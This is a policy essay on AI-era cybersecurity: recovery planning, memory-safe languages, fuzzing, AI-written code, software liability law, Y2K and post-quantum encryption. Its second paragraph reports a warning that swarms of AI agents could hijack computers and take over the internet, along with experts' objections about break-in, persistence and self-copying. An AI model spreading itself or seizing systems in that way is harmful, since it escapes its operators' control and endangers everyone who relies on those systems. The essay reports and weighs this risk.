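Some experts think established controls can manage most of the danger. Johnson (2026) spoke to several of them in September for *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne said people were using cybersecurity as an excuse to argue about AI doom when they should be strengthening their systems. Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, said companies could limit what AI agents may do and watch for unusual behaviour, though this would sacrifice some speed and capability.

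Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could create a network of hijacked computers capable of taking over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei did not explain how the agents would break in, remain on the machines or escape the police. Matt Tait, formerly of GCHQ, added that Anthropic's best models need machines so specialised that the models could not copy themselves onto ordinary computers.

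These are good objections to the prediction that AI will take over the internet, but they are less reassuring for a hospital. A criminal can rent access to a model or run a smaller open-weight one, and does not need it to be able to copy itself. The more modest warnings are also harder to dismiss. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's current head, expects attackers to use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology on a large scale by 2028. Yet the NCSC's *Why ‘building strong foundations’ has never mattered more* (2026) maintains that basic security is still the best way to repel many of today's off-the-shelf attacks.

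A control can keep its relative value while the danger grows. In Microsoft's figures, attackers broke into accounts without a second factor about 127 times as often as accounts with one. If AI let attackers make 127 times as many equally effective attempts, protected accounts would be as unsafe as unprotected ones were in 2022. The second factor would still be well worth having, but it would no longer be enough. The actual increase in risk would be smaller, because many repeated attempts on the same account would fail for the same reason.

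The FortiGate attacker moved on from well-defended targets because the attacker lacked the skill to get in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, although the model started inside the network. If criminals get an equally capable model without safeguards, they can afford to keep trying to break into a small firm that would once have been too much trouble.

Better data could settle much of this dispute. Investigators could record which basic controls each victim had in place and whether the attacker used AI. If break-ins rise sharply at organisations without the controls but barely rise at those with them, Guerrero-Saade and Hartman are right. If they rise sharply in both groups, basic controls are no longer enough. AISI could also rerun Zero Energy with the missing patches installed, the Windows password protection switched on and a security team watching.

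The UK could also measure the effect of Cyber Essentials properly. If more suppliers want free certification than the scheme can handle at once, officials could choose by lottery who goes first and compare the two groups' insurance claims a year later. The lottery would keep careful firms from being overrepresented in the certified group. If 5% of firms normally have a serious incident each year and certification halves that rate, about 900 firms in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

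### Preparing to fail safely

Some attacks will succeed whatever defences are in place, so organisations also need to be able to keep essential services running and recover quickly. In November 2023, attackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Controllers of this type often still had their factory password. Staff kept the water flowing by switching the pumping station to manual operation.

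Manual operation also limited the damage when hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015. Engineers drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, which restored power within about six hours. The control systems took months to recover fully. A utility could not have done this if its equipment had no manual controls, or if every employee who knew how to use them had retired.

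The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that small operators hold a "Day Without Internet", when staff run the service without a connection. Its advice on equipment is "if you can't protect it, disconnect it". A water company that tries a day offline may find that its pumps work but that it cannot order chemicals, and that it cannot reach its engineers because their phone numbers are in an online directory.

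Hospitals have fewer manual alternatives. Nurses can keep records on paper, but nobody can read a scan without a computer. Research by the health economists Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay found that US hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer patients in the first week of a ransomware attack, and that deaths rose among patients already in hospital when the attack began. Recovery time therefore matters more for a hospital than for most businesses.

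Backups help only if the attacker cannot destroy them too, and the FortiGate attacker targeted backup servers. AWS recommends separating these servers from the rest of the network and keeping copies that even an administrator cannot change. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 46% of ransomware victims whose backups survived had fully recovered within a week, compared with 26% of those whose backups the attackers had damaged. Recovery typically cost the second group eight times as much. The difference is large, although Sophos sells security products and the second group may have had weaker defences generally.

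A backup also has to work when staff need it. The surest test is to restore a whole system onto a spare machine, check that staff can use it, and time the process. Staff should install missing patches before reconnecting a restored system, because the copy may contain the flaw that let the attacker in or the attacker's back door.

Suppose a clinic has a 5% chance each year of an attack that stops its computers. If recovery takes 21 days, the clinic loses an average of about one day a year. Halving the chance of an attack would save about half a day a year. Practising recovery until it takes five days would save about 0.8 days a year, and would help however the attacker got in.

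Britain's planned ban on ransomware payments makes this preparation more urgent, because a hospital without a working backup could no longer pay to get its data back. Even now, paying often fails to recover all the data. Supporters of the ban expect criminals to lose interest in hospitals that cannot pay, but some criminals will attack anyway.

There is little direct evidence that exercises shorten recovery. In IBM's 2023 survey, data breaches cost organisations that did a lot of incident planning and testing $1.49 million less than those that did little, but the better-prepared organisations may also have had better staff and equipment. The National Audit Office found that England's health department had a plan for a cyberattack before WannaCry but had never tested it locally. When the attack came, it was not immediately clear who should lead the response, and some staff had to use their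 own phones because email was down. Practice would plausibly have prevented these problems, but the findings do not show how much time it would have saved.

Exercises should also assume that outside specialists will be busy, because AI could let one group attack many small organisations at once. If a region's specialists can handle ten recoveries at a time and each takes two weeks, the last of 100 victims waits 18 weeks for help to begin. Neighbouring hospitals may be unable to take extra patients if they are under attack too. CISA and the NCSC could ask operators to report how many hours they took to restore each essential service in exercises, and could compare these figures with recovery times in real attacks.

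## Writing software with fewer flaws

A clinic needs backups and practised staff partly because the software it buys has flaws. The makers could have fixed many of these before selling it, when one fix would have protected every customer, but they often have little reason to pay for the work.

### Why makers spend too little

Suppose the company that makes the hospital's scan-sharing program could spend $100,000 on a security review that would prevent an expected $1 million in damage to its customers. If the company bears only 5% of that damage, mostly through lost sales, the review saves it $50,000, so it will probably skip the review. It would gain from the review only if it bore more than 10% of the damage.

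The share of losses that a software maker actually bears can be much smaller. After CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024, Delta Air Lines put its losses at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that the contract capped the company's liability in the "single-digit millions", less than 2% of that amount. The stock market adds only mild pressure. Telang and Wattal found in 2007 that a software maker's share price fell about 0.6% on average when someone announced a flaw in its products.

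Buyers could reward careful software makers if they could recognise them. A hospital comparing two programs can see their prices and features, but not which one has more undiscovered flaws, so it has no reason to pay extra for the safer one. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in the used car market in 1970, and the computer scientist Ross Anderson applied the idea to security in 2001. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act opens with the same problem, along with the costs that insecure products impose on society. AI may help large buyers, who can now have a model search a program for flaws before they sign the contract, although many licences forbid reverse-engineering.

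### Memory errors

A program keeps its data items side by side in memory, and a memory error happens when it reads or writes outside the space reserved for one of them. Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, is an example. A visitor could check that a server was still connected by sending it a word and the word's length, and the server would send the word back. An attacker could send one letter but state a length of 64,000. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so the server returned the letter plus roughly 64,000 characters of whatever lay next to it in memory, which could include passwords or secret keys. Writing outside the reserved space can be worse, because it may let an attacker take over the machine.

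Researchers described memory errors in 1972, according to *Secure by Design* (2024), a paper by Google's security engineers. The errors persist because C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems, leave memory checks to the programmer. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Python and Rust check automatically. Rust does most of its checking before the program runs, so it is fast enough for an operating system. According to CISA figures reported by Cybersecurity Dive, memory errors cause two thirds of the flaws in code written in memory-unsafe languages, and more than half of critical open-source projects use such languages.

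A safer language does not prevent every mistake. The hospital program's file routine would be just as dangerous in Rust, because its programmer forgot to check which files visitors may see. Java is also a safer language, and Log4Shell was a flaw in a Java program.

### Android's record

Google began writing more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages around 2019, when memory errors accounted for 76% of the system's vulnerabilities. That share fell to 24% in 2024 (Google, *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*, 2024) and below 20% in 2025 (Vander Stoep, *Rust in Android*, 2025).

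The number of memory errors in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, so their share did not fall just because other flaws became more common. Those other flaws appear to have risen from about 70 to about 114, based on the same figures, but the total still roughly halved. Google says memory errors tend to be more severe than other flaws and easier to attack remotely. There was no comparison group, and Google was also making its older code safer by other means.

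Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. Vander Stoep puts the rate for Android's C and C++ code at about 1,000 per million lines, so 5 million lines of it would contain about 5,000. The true gap is probably smaller, since people have had less time to search the newer Rust code. But the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to change the conclusion that Rust code has far fewer memory vulnerabilities.

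The one near miss was in a part of an image library marked "unsafe", where Rust lets programmers bypass some of its checks. About 4% of Android's Rust code is marked this way. Android's memory manager would have stopped an attacker from using the error, which is a good reason to keep such defences even for safer code.

Rust also seems to have saved Google time. The company's programmers withdrew medium-sized and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes, and reviews of Rust code took 25% less time. Many of them write both languages, so the difference is unlikely to come only from better programmers choosing Rust. A smaller company would still have to train its staff first.

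These results largely predate the surge in flaws found with AI. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more fixes in one month than Google's figures imply for all of 2024. The counts are not strictly comparable, because the monthly updates also cover chip makers' components. If memory errors still make up a small share of the larger total, the case for safer languages will be stronger.

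### Why old code improves without a rewrite

Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024, yet its memory errors had become much rarer. The reason is that most flaws are in new or recently changed code, and people gradually find and fix the ones in older code. Google's simulation assumes that a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average. If programmers add 100 memory errors a year, the number in the code then levels off at 250. If they write all new code in a safe language from now on, the number remaining after t years is

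250 × exp(−t/2.5).

After five years, about 34 flaws are left, even though nobody has rewritten any old code. On this assumption, five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. A broader study of open-source projects, cited by Google, found that flaws lasted longer, which lowers the factor to 3.4.

Ozment and Schechter measured the same depletion in OpenBSD, and the evidence has the same weakness in both cases, because researchers can calculate lifetimes only for flaws that somebody found. If older methods missed a whole group of flaws, those flaws did not decline. Claude Mythos Preview's discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD suggests that such groups exist. Writing new code safely is still the best first step, but AI strengthens the case for also replacing old code that handles data from untrusted sources. Google has already replaced the parts of its Chromium browser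 that read web fonts and one common type of image.

### Translating old code and proving it correct

Replacing old code by hand is slow, so DARPA started a programme in 2024 to translate C into Rust automatically. Earlier tools could do this, but they marked most of their output "unsafe", which gives up much of Rust's protection.

AI models do better at translating code. In February 2026 Andreas Kling, who leads the Ladybird browser project, described using them to move part of its JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. They produced about 25,000 lines in two weeks, work that Kling estimated would have taken months by hand. Kling chose what to translate and in what order, and required the new version to produce exactly the same output as the old one. Few programs have such a complete test, and Kling admitted that the code still read like translated C++.

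A translation also carries over mistakes in the program's logic, and a rewrite can add new ones. In October 2025 the Linux distribution Ubuntu tried to improve security by replacing a set of basic commands with versions that people had rewritten in Rust. An error in the new date command stopped some machines from checking for updates automatically, which left them without patches.

A proof can give more assurance than testing because it covers every possible input, not just the ones tried. For the hospital program, a proof could show that the file routine never returns anything outside the scans folder, whatever the visitor types. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, the small core of an operating system, did exactly what its specification required. It had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a proof for a program of a million lines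 would take more than 2,000 person-years.

AI is making proofs much easier to produce. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, had Claude rewrite the compression library zlib in Lean. Claude proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. Another researcher, Kiran Gopinathan, then ran many test inputs through the program and found no memory errors in the proved code. The tests did find a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, and a crash in a part of the program that the proof did not cover.

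A proof about a program covers only the properties someone chose to prove, and it relies on the software beneath the program working correctly. A hospital program proven to return only scans could still give them to the wrong doctor. The best candidates for proof are small components with a clear job that many products share, such as encryption libraries.

### OSS-Fuzz, an earlier automated flaw-finder

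Fuzzing is an older way to search for flaws automatically. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and records which ones crash it. Both attackers and defenders can use fuzzing. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in December 2016 to run fuzzers continuously on important open-source projects. Google supplied the computers for free, and maintainers supplied a short piece of code, called a harness, that passes the inputs to their program.

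| Date | Projects | Bugs | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | Over 1,000 | 264 possible |
| August 2023 | 1,000 | 36,000 | Over 10,000 |
| May 2025 | 1,000 | 50,000 | Over 13,000 |

The first row comes from *OSS-Fuzz* (Chang, Arya and colleagues, 2017), the second from Google's description of the project, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, and the third from *OSS-Fuzz Delivers Continuous Fuzzing for 1,000+ OSS Projects*.

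Defenders had several advantages. Google reported the flaws privately and normally gave maintainers 90 days before publication. Each report came with an input that caused the crash, so maintainers rarely wasted time on false alarms. OSS-Fuzz also tested new code soon after programmers added it, often before it reached users. An attacker would have had to build harnesses for each project and pay for the computers. In 2021, Ding and Le Goues studied 23,907 of the bugs and found that developers often fixed them quickly. Nobody seems to have measured how many attacks this prevented, but maintainers fixed many of the flaws before anyone else reported them.

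Several of these conditions are weaker with AI. A fuzzer produces a crash, which used to take a specialist days or weeks to turn into an attack. An AI model can also write the exploit, so it is more useful to attackers. Reports also arrive faster. Anthropic alone had submitted about 5,000 by early November 2026, compared with about 13,000 from OSS-Fuzz in more than eight years. Kilian and Ingram (2026), who work at Google, write in *From Finding to Fixing* that AI scanners also give more false alarms and cost too much for most projects to run continuously.

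Fuzzing misses many flaws. It mostly finds errors that make a program crash, and it can test only the code that a harness reaches. When the FuzzingBrain project repaired a faulty OpenSSL harness in 2026, it found a minor flaw that had been in the code for 25 years. AI can also write harnesses. SC Media reports that Google's AI-written harnesses tested 370,000 more lines of code in 272 projects and found 26 flaws. AI and fuzzing work well together because AI can identify code to test and fuzzing can confirm that a flaw is real.

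The most useful lesson for policy is that Google paid for the whole service, including finding flaws, confirming them and reporting them privately. OSS-Fuzz now also attaches AI-written patches to some reports. A government could fund a similar service with AI by paying for scans of each new version of widely used open-source programs before release, when flaws can be fixed without an embargo or any action from operators.

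### Does AI-written code add flaws?

Programmers now use AI to write much of their new code, which matters because new code contains the most flaws. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave more than 100 models 80 programming tasks that each had a safe and an unsafe solution. The models produced unsafe solutions 45% of the time. The average was almost the same in Veracode's spring 2026 update, although the best reasoning models did better. Veracode, which sells tools for checking code, designed the tasks to expose mistakes, so the 45% figure doesn't measure how much ordinary AI-written code is unsafe.

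*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used larger tasks from real open-source projects. An AI agent based on Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code for 61% of them, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. The researchers chose tasks in which human programmers had also introduced a vulnerability.

It is harder to establish whether AI writes less secure code than people do. Cotroneo and colleagues (2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of code by people and by three AI models, and found more high-risk vulnerabilities in the AI-written code. The models they tested were much weaker than today's and wrote short pieces of code that no one reviewed. Researchers at Georgia Tech studied real software and traced 35 of the CVE entries from March 2026 to AI-written code, up from 6 in January. These are a tiny share of all entries, but the researchers could count only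 cases where the AI tool had left a trace.

The evidence suggests AI-written code adds flaws when nobody checks it, but does not show that the best current models make more mistakes per line than people do. The volume of code may matter more than the error rate. If a team uses AI to write four times as much code, the code must average a quarter as many flaws per line to keep the total the same.

AI also lowers the cost of preventing flaws. A model can write Rust about as easily as C++, which removes much of the cost of retraining programmers. Models can also search code for flaws before release. Software makers should use a different model for this than the one that wrote the code, because a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

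### What European law will require

The Cyber Resilience Act's design rules apply to products that makers put on the EU market from 11 December 2027. Under the Act (text on EUR-Lex), a product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, come with secure settings and limit the ways outsiders can get in. Makers must also test each product's security regularly and fix flaws "without delay".

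They must provide these fixes, normally for free, for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless its expected life is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the month and year when support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years. Fines for breaking these rules are as high as those for breaking the Act's reporting rules.

The ban on selling products with known exploitable flaws can discourage makers from looking for them. A maker that finds 200 such flaws with a strong model has to fix them before selling the product, but could have sold it unfixed if it had never looked. The duty to test limits this problem, but the Act does not specify how thorough the tests must be. Officials could address this by treating any flaw that a widely available model finds easily as one the maker should have known about.

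Makers also have little time to learn what the rules mean in practice. The European Commission issued non-binding guidance with 67 examples in July 2026, according to its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The first European standard supporting the Act came out on 18 November, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That left makers about 13 months before the deadline. The design rules also do not cover products already on the market unless the maker changes them substantially, so many insecure devices will stay in use well into the 2030s.

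The UK has had narrower rules for consumer devices since April 2024. Manufacturers may not use easily guessed default passwords, and they must state how long they will provide security updates and who to contact about a security flaw. The rules do not set a minimum support period.

### Who pays when software causes harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people sue for harm caused by a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Under the text on the legal website Lexaris, software counts as a product whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. The law firm Reed Smith notes that a product can be defective because its maker fails to provide security updates,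 and that makers cannot exclude their liability by contract.

A criminal's attack does not excuse the maker if a defect in its product also contributed to the harm. The maker can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the technical knowledge of the time, but this will be harder to argue once anyone can run a model that finds the flaw in an hour. Countries may also remove this defence in some cases.

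The Directive's main limit is the kind of harm it covers. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the Directive compensates people for injury but not for lost money. It also covers damaged property and lost personal data, and Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that Germany's version lets consumers claim for data loss. If ransomware got into a hospital through a defective program and delayed an operation, a patient injured by the delay could sue the program's maker, but the hospital could not use the Directive to recover the cost of rebuilding its systems. Since most damage from cyberattacks falls on organisations, the maker in the earlier example might still bear less than the 10% that would make its review worthwhile.

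Supporters of wider liability for software makers argue that the maker can fix a flaw once for everybody, while thousands of customers would each have to protect themselves. Opponents reply that all large programs contain flaws and that the customer may have ignored a patch for a year. Courts would have to separate the harm caused by the flaw from the harm caused by the customer's delay, and makers might become less willing to admit flaws if each admission could help someone sue them.

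Evidence from other industries suggests that liability's effect on innovation depends on how large the liability is. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that American manufacturers with moderate liability costs spent more on research, while those with very high costs spent less. Liability can also drive away suppliers. In the early 1990s, patients sued the makers of raw materials used in defective medical implants, and some suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Galasso and Luo (2022) found that new implant patents fell sharply as a result. Congress passed a law protecting the suppliers in 1998.

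One compromise is to protect software makers from liability if they can show they followed recognised practices, such as using memory-safe languages for new code and fixing serious flaws by a deadline. A court can judge this more easily than whether a particular flaw was avoidable. The list of practices would need frequent updates as AI models improve.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that EU lawmakers are split over whether to bring back separate AI liability rules that the Commission had dropped. A Green member compared AI to an exploding phone charger, arguing that nobody would call such a charger innovative.

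### The American pledge

The Biden administration proposed in 2023 to make software companies liable for insecure products, but Congress did not act. CISA instead launched a secure-by-design pledge in May 2024 that is voluntary and not legally binding. It began with 68 companies, and more than 300 have signed since. Signatories promised to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, including wider use of multi-factor authentication, fewer default passwords and reductions in entire classes of flaws, such as memory errors.

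Some signatories have published progress reports, but each company chose its own measures, and CISA does not appear to have published an independent assessment. Without one, nobody can tell whether signing led companies to improve or whether they signed because they were already improving. Signing did not guarantee secure products. Ivanti was among the first signatories, and by December 2024 attackers were exploiting a memory error in its remote access product before a patch existed. The two officials who led the initiative, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left CISA in April 2025.

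The US government also has less influence as a customer than it had planned. Federal agencies used to require software suppliers to sign a form confirming that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office, which had called this process burdensome, made the form optional. A signed form is weak evidence of secure code, but companies that mislead the government can still face legal claims. In 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold agencies products with security flaws while claiming to meet security standards. It did not admit the allegations.

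The courts will largely decide whether private customers can recover losses caused by faulty software. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta to pursue most of its case against CrowdStrike, including a claim of gross negligence, which may let Delta recover more than the contract's cap on damages. If Delta wins, other software makers will have a reason to test their updates more carefully, even without a new law.

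### Open-source authors

When the EU proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, open-source groups warned that volunteers could face the same duties as Microsoft. The final law exempts people who contribute code to projects they are not responsible for, and software that its makers do not earn money from. Stewards, such as the foundations behind large projects, must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but cannot be fined. The Product Liability Directive also excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

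A company that builds free code into its product is responsible for flaws in that code. If a company uses a volunteer's image library in a smart door lock and the library contains a memory error, the company must deal with the flaw and may have to compensate anyone the flaw harms. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, it must also tell the maintainer about the flaw and share any fix it has written. This puts the cost of flaws on a business that earns money from the code and gives it a reason to help the maintainer.

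The boundary is less clear for projects that earn some money. A developer who accepts donations without seeking a profit is exempt, but one who charges more than the cost of support may count as a manufacturer. heise online's *Software providers beware* notes that lawyers were still debating how far the exemptions reach. According to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*, Parliament had also wanted to exempt very small software firms if another company would be liable. The final version only lets a larger company that uses a small firm's software agree not to recover its costs from that firm.

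Even exempt authors may get more work, because companies need information about the code they use. In January 2022, after the Log4Shell vulnerability was disclosed, a large company sent Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, a list of security questions and demanded answers within 24 hours. The company had never paid for curl, and curl did not contain the faulty code. Stenberg offered to answer once the company had bought a support contract. More companies will have such questions under the new rules, and regulators could make clear that companies that need prompt answers from volunteers have to pay for them.

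## Acting before the danger arrives: the year 2000 problem and quantum-safe encryption

The benefits of safer code take years to appear, so governments have to start on it before attacks force them to. They have prepared for a computing danger at least twice. In the late 1990s they pushed organisations to correct the way programs stored dates, and now they are pushing organisations to replace encryption that a future quantum computer could break.

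### Two missing digits

Early programmers saved memory by storing only the last two digits of a year. A hospital program that worked out ages by subtraction would have given the age of a patient born in 1931 as 68 in 1999 and minus 31 in 2000. The same mistake threatened payrolls, pensions and bank interest. Many people also feared that chips inside lifts, power stations and medical equipment would stop working.

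The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) puts American spending on the problem at about $100 billion, including $8.5 billion by the federal government. Worldwide estimates went as high as $500 billion.

Nobody could postpone 1 January 2000, so every manager had the same deadline. A House subcommittee publicly graded federal agencies, and the Energy Department said the report cards got senior managers' attention. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), the share of critical federal systems that could handle the new dates rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. The Securities and Exchange Commission put pressure on private firms by reminding listed companies that the fraud rules covered their statements about readiness, and by taking action against brokers that failed to report.

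Companies had been reluctant to tell each other what they had found, in case someone sued them over a mistake. The US *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act* (1998) reduced that risk. Anyone who sued over a false statement about readiness generally had to prove that the company knew it was false, meant to mislead or was reckless. The Act also let companies cooperate on repairs until July 2001 without breaking antitrust law, as long as they did not fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts.

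The 1998 law protected projections and plans as well as test results, so it is a useful template for extending the 2015 information-sharing law, which may not cover an AI developer's warning about its next model. The Senate committee thought the 1998 law had encouraged sharing, but nobody seems to have measured its effect separately.

### Did the money prevent a disaster?

Very little went wrong when the year changed to 2000. A US military system for processing satellite intelligence failed and took until 3 January to recover fully. Wind-shear warning systems for air traffic control stopped at eight sites for about two hours. By mid-February, Medicare contractors had received more than 50,000 claims dated 1900 or 2099.

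In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) argued that most of the money spent on the year 2000 problem was wasted. He pointed out that countries that did little had no more trouble than those that did a lot. Italy's official body for the problem did not meet until February 1999, and Italy repaired only critical systems. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing also reopened normally in January. Quiggin thought most organisations should have repaired their few essential systems in advance and fixed the rest if they failed. Many organisations had begun their 2000 financial year during 1999 without serious problems, which suggested that the danger was exaggerated.

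Defenders of the programme gave several explanations for why other countries had few failures, including that these countries depended less on computers. Quiggin found this absurd for Italy and noted that countries with older systems should have had more faults. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under the United Nations, replied that the differences in spending were smaller than they looked. But its own spending index, which adjusts for how many automated systems a country had, ranges from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden, so it is still mostly unexplained why countries that spent far less also had few failures.

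Hidden failures do not explain why low spenders did about as well as high spenders. Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate committee, said many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their failures, according to Deseret News. But Italy would have struggled to hide a national power cut, and high spenders under-reported too. Britain and Australia reported no incidents to the Center even though the news media had found some.

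The best reply is that late starters used the early starters' work. In 1996 a repair cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and experts expected a shortage of programmers to push that above $4. Automatic tools instead cut it to a few cents. At three cents a line, repairing a program of 500,000 lines would cost $15,000, compared with at least $500,000 in 1996. Early starters had also established which equipment was safe, so others did not have to test it again. Quiggin answered that, in that case, Australia could have waited too. Perhaps it could have, but somebody had to go first, and a country that waits risks the tools not arriving in time.

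Programmers also found real faults in testing. Twenty-five years later, in the blog post *Y2K*, a software engineer who had worked on medical laboratory systems told Quiggin that their team had found date faults that would have affected a company handling tests for millions of patients. A simultaneous failure would have created a backlog of urgent tests on samples that spoil. Quiggin objected to checking microwave ovens, but agreed that repairs had been worthwhile for essential systems that relied on correct dates.

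The evidence supports each side, but for different systems. The clearest waste was in checking embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of the chips to fail, but tests late in 1999 put the rate at 0.001%. Suppose a check costs $1,000 and a failure would cost $100,000. At a 2.5% failure rate, the check avoids an expected loss of $2,500 and is worth doing, but at 0.001% it avoids an expected loss of only $1.

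Officials had little reason to cut back when the estimate fell. Quiggin observed that they risked blame for any failure if they skipped a check, but if they ordered too many, they could credit the checks when nothing failed. AI security programmes create the same incentive. Fixing systems only after they fail is also a worse strategy against attackers than against date errors, because a wrong date on a bill is easy to notice and correct, but a hospital cannot undo the theft of a patient's record.

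### Mosca's inequality

Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful amount of time, such as finding the prime factors of a very large number. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could solve them quickly. Nobody is known to have built one, but spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later if one is built. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting such messages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*).

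The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, replacing the encryption takes y years, and attackers will be able to break it in z years, there is trouble when

x + y > z.

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 25 years, needs seven years to replace its encryption, and a suitable quantum computer is 15 years away. A record sent just before the replacement is finished must stay secret until year 32, but a spy who copied it in transit could read it from year 15. Finishing sooner would expose fewer records, but even a record sent today must stay secret until year 25. To keep every record safe, the hospital would have had to finish ten years ago. The same seven-year project would be fast enough for payment details that lose their value after three years, because the last ones sent under the old encryption would be worthless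 by year ten.

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update, do not need to stay secret. Attackers cannot exploit them until they can forge them, so x is zero. But a water company's controller may stay in service for 20 years with a signature check that nobody can replace, which would make y 20 years for any such controller bought today. The NSA has warned that some equipment on sale now may be impossible to secure later.

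### Deadlines and progress

Past replacements of cryptographic algorithms have been slow. In 2005, researchers published a serious weakness in SHA-1, a function used in digital signatures. The main browsers stopped accepting it in website certificates in 2017, and NIST plans to retire it fully by the end of 2030.

NIST published its first three quantum-safe standards in August 2024. The main ones are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces signatures. A 2026 executive order brought the deadline for US federal agencies forward from 2035. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports the new date as 2030, while Coker (2026), in *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, reports it as 2031. The British dates below come from guidance the NCSC issued in March 2025.

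| Date | Who | What they should have done |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | Buyers of new US national security systems | Bought only quantum-safe equipment |
| 2028 | UK organisations | Found where they use vulnerable encryption and made a plan |
| 2029 | Google | Replaced its own encryption |
| 2030 or 2031 | US federal agencies | Completed the change |
| 2031 | UK organisations | Made the most urgent replacements |
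| 2035 | UK organisations | Completed the change |

If data has to stay secret for ten years, an agency that finishes switching to quantum-safe encryption in 2030 is safe as long as nobody can break the old encryption before 2040. An agency that finishes in 2035 needs the old encryption to last until 2045.

Deadlines have not yet led agencies to do enough work. *OMB issues instructions for agency migration to quantum-proof encryption* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House budget office told agencies to replace their encryption in phases and submit plans. *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds* (Geller, 2026) reports that in October GAO found agencies were failing to prepare. The cost does not look prohibitive. In 2024 the White House estimated that the migration would cost $7.1 billion over ten years, excluding national security systems,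 which is less than the government spent on the year 2000 problem even before adjusting for inflation.

Progress is much faster where a few companies can make the change for everyone. The internet company Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that quantum-safe key agreement protected more than half of the web traffic it received from people, mainly because browser makers had switched it on in updates. This protects messages from being decrypted later, but it does not protect digital signatures or old hospital equipment.

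### When AI weakens the replacement

AI has made it less certain how long the new encryption will last. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack by Claude Mythos Preview on HAWK, a proposed quantum-safe signature scheme. The model took about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026), and cut the work needed to break the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, and no deployed system used HAWK. Finding a weakness before a scheme is adopted costs much less than replacing a standard already in use.

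On 30 November Anthropic published results that affect the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, in which certain problems seem to be hard even for quantum computers. As the lattice grows, the work needed for Anthropic's new quantum attack increases much more slowly than for earlier attacks. As an illustration, if an attack takes 2^n steps, doubling n from 64 to 128 multiplies the work by 2^64. If it takes 2^((log₂ n)²) steps, the same doubling multiplies the work by only about 8,000.

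The attack is impractical despite the slow growth. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), at the sizes in use it needs far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are also impractical. The group expects others to improve the attack but does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. It recommends continuing the move to quantum-safe encryption, since a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources.

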